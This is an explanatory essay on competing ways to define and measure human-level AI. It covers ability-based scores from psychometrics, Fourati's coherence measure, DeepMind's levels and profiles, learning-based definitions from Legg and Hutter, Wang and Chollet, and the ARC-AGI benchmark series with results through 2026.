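A job test depends on which work people pay for. Several researchers would rather start from the abilities that people use in any work, paid or unpaid, such as memory, reasoning and hearing. On this view, a system is human-level when it matches people on each of these abilities, regardless of its economic effects. The 2012 roadmap took a similar approach and listed 14 areas of competence, but it had no rigorous method for choosing them. The newer proposals take their lists from psychology, where researchers have tried for about a century to work out how many mental abilities people have.

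### How psychologists count abilities

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. People who know many words will probably know many facts too, and people who are good at pattern puzzles will tend to be good at number series. Scores on the first two tests will be less closely related to scores on the last two. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce these relationships.

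In the simplest case there is one factor, and a person's standardised score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where $f$ is the person's standing on the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_j$ covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If two tests have only this factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.8 for general knowledge, it should be 0.72. Psychologists work in the other direction, starting from the correlations and looking for the factors and loadings that fit them best. The method doesn't name the factors. Somebody has to look at the tests that load on one and decide to call it, say, acquired knowledge.

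The best-known map of abilities drawn this way is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It combines the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with that of John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data for a 1993 book. The map has three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Those that correlate form the broad abilities in the middle, such as processing speed or reasoning about new problems. People who do well in one broad ability also tend to do well in the others, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top accounts for this overlap. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

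Psychologists had a definition of general intelligence long before AI researchers began arguing about one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate made little reference to the psychologists' definition.

### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply CHC theory to machines. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Gary Marcus signed this definition without accepting every detail. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, is another of the paper's 33 authors.

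They divide cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and count a system with all 100 points as an AGI. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Everything from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
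| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that familiar routines won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Sorting nonsense words, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures, folding shapes in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
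| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. Psychologists test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

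Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam. A grader decides whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This approach should keep the definition from going out of date as quickly as a benchmark does. But they acknowledge that two graders can give the same model different totals, so the 57 is best read as a careful estimate by people who know the scheme well.

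The weights are also a choice, since factor analysis doesn't require them. A system can earn one point for planning, the same as for judging simple musical patterns or responding quickly to a signal. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

### What the 57 points contain

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images or more than one sense. GPT-4 scored zero on all of these because, in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, it could not process pictures or sound. A good part of the rise therefore reflects new kinds of input and output. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning, which is better evidence that the model had become more intelligent in the everyday sense.

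Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 22 were in the three memory domains. It could not retain anything from one day to the next, and it often stated invented facts with confidence. Yet it got full marks in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", and the term has spread. It means that a system far exceeds people on some abilities and falls below them on others.

Developers can hide an AI system's weak abilities by relying on its strong ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a language model with a very large context window (the text it can consider at once) can make up for missing long-term memory by rereading earlier material, until there is too much to fit. Internet search similarly compensates for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues think people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is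 likely to arrive.

Their scale shows weaknesses better than strengths, because no domain can score above ten points. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This would add nothing to the total, since GPT-5 already had all ten points in mathematics. The cap suits the definition, which only requires a system to match an educated adult, but some of the most striking progress of 2026 would not raise the score.

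Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, but without an official update, nobody can say how close the newer models came.

Some newer evidence of jaggedness comes from a Google test of 544 prompts, which Kelly (2026) introduced in November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The questions are simple, and the test checks whether models get them right every time instead of just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to stay right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted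 for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so vision, where GPT-5 scored four points out of ten, still looks like a weak spot. However, these results can't be converted into points on the 2025 scale.

### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their total score, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile (the set of separate scores) alongside the total.

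Fares Fourati of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, wants to change the sum itself. An ordinary average assumes that abilities can compensate for one another. The *generalised mean* makes the amount of compensation adjustable. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to low scores. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the scores' product. At $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

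Two systems can both average 50 even if one scores 50 in all ten domains and the other scores 100 in five and zero in the rest.

| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 50 | 50 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 50 | 25 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 50 | about 0 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 50 | about 0 |
| Average over all $p$ from −1 to 1 | 50 | about 12 |

For the second row, the square root of 100 is 10, so the uneven system's mean square root is 5, and squaring that gives 25.

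The last row is the kind of score that Fourati proposes. He thinks the ordinary average is too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh, so he averages over the whole range between them:

$$\text{Coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

On this measure GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7. (Fourati worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the later version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.)

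The coherence score of 24 depends heavily on the zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati calculates that if a successor raised that zero to 30 per cent and improved in nothing else, the ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, while the coherence score would more than double, to over 50. Such a large increase may be right if memory really is holding everything else back. A funder who used the score to set priorities would certainly put money into memory.

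The result also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero and a harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using one-millionth of full marks reproduces his geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. Using one-thousandth would give a geometric mean of 31 per cent and a coherence score of about 29, even though no memory test could distinguish between scores that small.

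Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. The measure's 24 per cent is closer to those results than the ordinary average of 58 per cent. I don't find this persuasive, because scores on a reasoning test depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and an easier set could just as well have produced scores near 58 per cent.

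Fourati argues that in people, severe weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole. After a surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories and needed care for the rest of his life, which supports Fourati. Yet psychologists measured his IQ at 112, above average, two years after the operation. Some zeros also matter much less to intelligence than others. A blind mathematician with full marks in the other nine domains would average 90 but have a coherence score of only about 38. The formula treats all ten domains alike, so her zero for vision lowers the score as much as a zero for memory like Molaison's would.

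A system with full marks in every domain scores 100 whatever the value of $p$. Two groups using different values of $p$ could therefore agree exactly on what AGI is and still disagree about whether GPT-5 was more than halfway there or less than a quarter of the way.

### From levels to profiles at Google DeepMind

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. It defines most of the performance levels by comparison with people.

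| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue was a Virtuoso only at chess. ChatGPT counted as Emerging AGI in 2023 because it could attempt a wide range of tasks with modest skill. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but the paper does not list the tasks to test.

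In a 2026 framework that builds on the levels, Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on psychological tests. Their list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' list but differs considerably. It treats attention and metacognition as separate domains, but not mathematics or reading.

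The two groups disagree most clearly about speed. It makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately for every faculty.

The protocol has three stages. First, the system takes a broad set of tests, each aimed at a particular ability. The tests should vary in format and how hard people find them, the questions should be private, and an independent party should check the tests and the results. Second, a representative sample of adults takes the same tests. Third, the researchers draw a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

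Percentiles show how a system compares with people. If a system recalls 12 words out of 20 after an hour, we can't judge from that score alone whether its memory is good. If 80 people out of 100 recall fewer, we know it is better than most. Burnell and colleagues also want error margins on each result, because a model may not always answer the same question the same way. They considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum.

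A system with uneven abilities could qualify as a Competent AGI under the 2023 levels, which required competence at only "most tasks", and still fall short of the 2026 profile that requires above-median scores on all ten faculties. DeepMind's researchers in effect raised the requirement for breadth, though the 2026 paper does not say which profile would count as AGI.

### The competition for missing tests

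The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a competition with Kaggle, a website for data science contests, offering $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

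One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE checks how accurately a model estimates its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when its confidence is low. A model may rate an answer as probably wrong and still give it. The researchers tried the test on eight models.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by zxsimon, describes a winning entry for executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player has to notice and switch plans. In one run, Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building. Another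 set of games, loosely modelled on Pokémon battles, was harder for the models, though all five people who tried it found it easy.

Five volunteers are far from a representative sample of adults. Anyone with a good idea can write a test in a month, but recruiting hundreds of people to take every test requires an organisation with money, and the competition did not pay for that. Its judging also drew criticism. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints that AI had written another grand-prize entry, but it is an opinion piece on a marketing site and gives no evidence beyond the complaints.

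### Which people should the machine match?

The three proposals compare machines with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues choose adults skilled at the task, and Burnell and colleagues choose a cross-section of adults who have finished secondary school.

A program's percentile can depend heavily on the people it is compared with. A program that knows 50 words of Finnish would beat almost everyone in a representative sample of Americans on a Finnish vocabulary test, because most of them know none, but it would come last among Finnish speakers. Percentiles of the general population are therefore a low bar for any skill that few people have learned, but they are much more meaningful for remembering a face or following a conversation. Skilled adults are a better comparison for translation or surgery, but each task then has its own reference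 group, and no single group takes all the tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues' standard is coherent, but it is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Their examples include an integral, the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss at least two of these. They explain that a score of 100 represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, not just a person with a degree.

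How much higher is unclear, because the table of scores doesn't include people. Suppose typical graduates would score 80. A machine that scored 85 would outperform them overall but still be 15 points short of AGI under the definition. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts lack robust human comparisons, and their protocol would clearly be better on this point if someone carried it out.

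Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their examples are in English and reflect a particular culture. One example is a question about who is president of the United States. Translating the question is easy, but deciding what an educated person in Hanoi should know instead is much harder, and that decision could change a machine's knowledge score.

### Do human factors exist in machines?

Factor analysis summarises how people differ. It lets a psychologist draw broad conclusions from a short test, because people's abilities are correlated. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably do reasonably well on other memory tasks, and limits on working memory also tend to limit reasoning. We can draw similar conclusions from a language model's score on the digit test only if these abilities are also correlated in machines.

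GPT-4's profile suggests that cognitive abilities may not rise together in AI. It scored full marks for working memory with text and zero for reasoning. This is only one model, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many AI capabilities do rise together. But those capabilities rise with the computing power used in training, so a general factor among language models might mostly measure the size of the training run.

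*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardised instructions let different laboratories repeat a test, but don't show that it measures the same property in machines as in people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers have to check again how scores relate to behaviour among AI systems. It cites a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. I expect ability tests to fare better, because it is easier to answer an attitude questionnaire insincerely than a mathematics problem. Still, the result shows that a well-established human test can be badly misleading when applied to machines.

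Burnell and colleagues have a partial answer. Their list describes what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it, so nothing in a machine has to correspond to human attention or memory. They call the list a starting point, and they expect that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack.

I think this saves the definition but makes it harder to test. Human abilities can serve as a standard even if machines are organised quite differently, just as a horse can serve as a standard for an engine's power. Among people, a few well-chosen tests can stand for a broad ability. Until somebody shows that the same holds for machines, a tester who wants to know whether a system can do 50 things will have to test close to all 50.

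### What a list of abilities leaves out

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in scores, so it can't detect anything that all adults do equally well. This limitation matters more for machines than for people. Nearly everybody gives the same answer when asked the same easy question twice, so there is no reason to award points for it in an IQ test. Humanity's First Exam found that the best models of 2026 lacked this consistency. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between a model's answers mainly as measurement noise, but for someone relying on the model it is a weakness in its own right, and an average score can conceal it.

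Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of motors and sensors. A system could therefore score 100 and still fail the coffee test. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, as part of generation, but say little about touch and smell. They add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so the blind mathematician would not be disqualified for lacking sight.

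Social skill has no domain of its own in the 2025 scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it is spread across several domains, with empathy under common sense, recognising facial emotion under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. This covers the component abilities, but a person may have all of them and still be bad at calming an angry customer. Burnell and colleagues' decision to test social cognition as a composite seems better to me, because it shows whether a system can use those abilities together.

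A system may also have an ability and not use it. Claude Haiku could describe its mistake on the farm but kept making it. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system's willingness to take risks, its values and its usual ways of solving problems affect how it will behave, and they leave these for separate study. They think creativity may be hard to isolate and measure objectively in a machine, but researchers can still test the processes behind it, such as flexible thinking, which is on their list.

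Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to success at work. As zxsimon points out, there is little such evidence for language models, and the connection weakens the further a test is from the task a model will do. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. For example, they expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long assignments, but they describe this expectation as theoretical. They say that anyone deploying a system for a particular job must still test it on that job.

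## Can human level be defined by how well a system learns?

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills of any kind. This avoids relying on lists of jobs, which go out of date, or lists of human abilities, which may not suit machines. They argue that no list of present skills can define intelligence, because developers could build every skill on it into a system that cannot learn a new one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Pei Wang, and François Chollet have each developed this idea in detail. They disagree about which resources a good learner should use sparingly, and none of their definitions makes clear what counts as human level.

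### An average over every possible environment

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Hutter proposed the most general version in 2007. They described intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the description into a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

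The agent, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves it. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum of the weighted expected rewards over all environments in $E$.

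Suppose $E$ contained only two environments, each with two levers. In the first, the left lever always pays. In the second, the paying lever follows a repeating pattern of left, right, right. Say their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer), which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A stubborn agent that always pulls the left lever gets the full reward in the first environment and a third of it in the second. A learner wastes some pulls on experiments and gets 0.9 and 0.8. Their scores are

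$$\Upsilon(\text{stubborn}) = \tfrac{1}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{32}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.135,$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{learner}) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.8) \approx 0.138.$$

The learner scores only slightly higher than the stubborn agent because the simpler environment counts four times as much. But if we add a third environment, as simple as the first, in which the right lever always gives a reward, the stubborn agent gains nothing and the learner's score rises to 0.25. The formula has no term for learning, but it gives higher scores to agents that learn because agents aren't told which environment they are in.

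The ranking can also depend on the programming language. If the patterned environment took 6 bits in another language instead of 5, the stubborn agent would win the original comparison by 0.130 to 0.125. Switching languages changes program lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

Nobody can calculate the full score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can calculate the complexity $K(\mu)$ of every environment. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through the environments in order, calculates the complexity of each, and generates the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the environment it generates would have a complexity of less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can find short programs for an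 environment, but they have no general way to prove that they have found the shortest.

They can still build tests based on the same idea. The AGI Society lists one, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents that think at very different speeds.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no ready method for a problem and lacks some of the relevant facts. Resources are insufficient when the system has too little time or memory to consider everything. A doctor in a crowded emergency department has both problems. A program that sorts lists has neither, since its programmer has given it a method that always works. Legg and Hutter's formula sets no limit on how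 long an agent may think between actions, so an agent could score well without coping with scarce resources, which Wang considers essential to intelligence.

In his later paper on measurement, Wang writes $S(t)$ for a system's score on a set of problems at time $t$, and $S'(t)$ for the rate at which the score is rising. A conventional program's score is constant, so its rate is zero. Most machine-learning systems improve during training and then level off, so their rate falls to zero when training ends. An adaptive system keeps learning throughout its life, at a rate that depends mostly on its design. These terms make his distinction between skill and intelligence more precise, with skill as the score and intelligence as something closer to the rate.

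Suppose one system scored 80 both a month ago and today, while another rose from 10 to 40. The first is more useful today, but the second is the better learner, and we couldn't have known this from today's scores alone. With people, we can infer more from a single score. They start life with roughly similar abilities, so a child who knows more than others of the same age has probably learned faster. Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, which Wang interprets as a rate of learning.

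The rate of improvement has its own problems as a measure. A system that scores 95 out of 100 can't keep gaining ten points a month, so testers would need a scale without a ceiling or a steady supply of new problems. The last ten points on a test may also be much harder to gain than the first ten. Wang recommends measuring how scores change with experience across many different tasks and treating each result as partial evidence, but he doesn't offer a finished test.

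### Skill relative to experience

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. As Wang quotes him, he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to three things. *Priors* are what the system knows or assumes before it starts, *experience* is the practice it gets, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations in the test differ from those it practised on. If we leave out some of the weights in Chollet's full formula, the idea is roughly

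$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Imagine two people who play an unfamiliar card game equally well by the end of an evening. One had never held a pack of cards, and the other had played a similar game for twenty years. The beginner reached the same skill with much less experience and so shows more intelligence. The definition also explains why Chollet wasn't satisfied with machines that beat people at Go. A developer can give a machine almost any level of skill at one game through enough built-in knowledge or practice.

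Chollet's and Wang's measures would sometimes rank learners differently. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself overnight learns very fast per hour but very slowly per game. Chollet's formula penalises it for needing millions of games, but a graph of its score against time shows rapid improvement. Which measure matters depends on how easily the system can get experience. A chess program can easily play more simulated games, but a robot that needs a thousand attempts to learn to carry a full cup will cause many spills while it learns.

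Chollet defined his quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He therefore published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), as a practical test.

### Where does the human level come in?

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams and colleagues objected that even if everyone accepted a mathematical definition of general intelligence, it wouldn't explain the "human-level" part of the goal. People have strong general abilities, but they learn some things better than others because these abilities favour the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops.

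Human vision, for example, relies on neighbouring points usually belonging to the same thing. If someone rearranges the pixels of every photograph by the same fixed rule, a person sees only static. The scrambled pictures still contain as much information as the originals, and a program that makes no assumptions about space can learn from them just as easily. A machine that outperforms everyone on scrambled pictures might therefore still do worse than a toddler at recognising things in a kitchen. Legg and Hutter's weights make this problem worse, because a realistic kitchen would take a very long program to generate and so would count for almost nothing.

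One reply is to change the weights. Adams and colleagues mention variants of the formula, including one by Ben Goertzel in 2010, that allow a bias towards particular environments. For example, an environment could count in proportion to how often people encounter it. This would answer the objection if somebody could specify the environments people live in, but Adams and colleagues considered that problem largely unsolved.

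Wang would drop the human standard instead. He thinks it would be "totally pointless" to test a robot on human problems if its senses are quite different from ours. He suggests ranking comparable systems against one another, so that a system more intelligent than 70 per cent of them would have an "IQ" of 70 until new systems were added to the list. This ranking is consistent with his definition, but it won't help a group whose goal is human-level AI.

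A more practical reply is to use people to set both the range of tasks and the standard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs Chollet's tests, takes this approach in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that people can, using no more resources than they do. Testers can then observe the human level by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and comparing how much experience each needs. The drawback is that no sample of tasks, however large, can prove that a system can learn every skill people can, although failing to learn one would show that it isn't AGI.

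### Puzzles with a few examples

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to erase everything except the largest shape. The rule changes from task to task, and the puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and simple notions of shape.

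The puzzles control for two of the quantities in Chollet's definition. Everyone gets the same few examples, and the puzzles rely on priors that nearly all people share. Wang still considers the test too narrow for his own system because it involves only vision.

People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 task, but machines did poorly on the test for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly improved scores. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's internal settings using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made rapid progress, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

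ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, in the same format but with rules that take several steps to work out. To keep the tasks secret, its designers tested more than 400 untrained people in person in San Diego, on rented computers. People took about five minutes per task on average. According to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, "100 per cent solvable" means that each task could be solved by some people, though no one person had to solve them all. A machine that scores 100 per cent may therefore do better than a typical participant.

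The table shows how quickly AI systems improved on each version. The early ARC-AGI-2 scores come from eWeek, the ARC-AGI-3 launch score from ARC Prize (2026), and the July 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable, because some come from competitions with tight limits on computing and others from the largest commercial models.

| Version | Released | What the solver does | Early AI score | Later AI score |
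|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from a few grids | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infers a rule with several steps | 0 to 1.3% (spring 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learns a game without instructions | 0.26% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

Smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the next year's competition passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. Her program ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

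### Did the systems learn, or had they practised?

A high score on the grid puzzles doesn't necessarily show efficient learning. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The test then contains little that is new to the model. The designers believe something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. They tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, though the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or colours.

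Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a program with 75 million adjustable settings, tiny by current standards, that had trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks after roughly four hours on one chip. It can't hold a conversation or do anything else, so the score is evidence that a specialised program can master the format.

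In Chollet's terms, the tests measure skill on new tasks, but not relative to all the experience behind it. Testers can reasonably assume that a person has had the experience of an ordinary life, but for a commercial model they would need to know what was in the training data, which companies rarely disclose.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes visible part of the experience a solver learns from. The solver plays a game on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, using at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game the solver moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and in another it turns and extends coloured mechanisms. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the solver learned earlier.

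The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also applied Kolmogorov's idea of complexity in a practical test of whether two games were really different, checking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions took 400 and 600 lines, for example, a joint solution of 500 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too alike.

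The score depends on *action efficiency*, meaning how few actions a player needs the first time they play a game. A brute-force search scores badly even if it eventually wins, because guessing wildly uses many actions. To set the human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so on a hard level the machine is compared with the more successful players.

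When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, the best AI score was 0.26 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 per cent until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the one that kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

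With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The designers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. By the test's measure, Astra had passed the human level less than six months after the launch.

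Later results widened the lead at the top. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, again with a harness that carries its reasoning forward. With the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with the harness that carries reasoning forward and 49.8 per cent with the standard one.

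### What the two Astra scores measure

The standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning. The other harness keeps that reasoning and compresses the record when it gets too long. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness, against 35.2 per cent with the first.

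OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings on, though no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's response that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not.

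For a definition based on learning, the higher score seems more informative about what Astra can learn when it can remember. A person who forgot every thought after each move, except what they had written on a notepad, would also learn games badly. The lower score is still useful because it shows how well the model selects what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

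Neither score takes account of thinking, so if a player imagines a thousand moves before making one, only the move made counts. This fits Chollet's definition, since imagined moves give no new experience of the game, but not Wang's, because he treats limited time and computing power as part of the problem that intelligence solves. A run of Astra over the semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. The human participants received about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, mostly for their time.

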